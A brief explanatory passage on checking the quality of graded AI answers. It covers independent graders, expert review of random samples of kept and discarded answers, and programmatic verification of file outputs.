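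Using different graders helps only where their errors differ. For a more independent check, people who know the subject can examine a random sample of both the kept and the discarded answers. If they looked only at low-scoring answers, they would miss the errors that the grader had approved. For computer tasks, a program can sometimes check the result without a model's judgment, for example by testing whether a file contains the right table.
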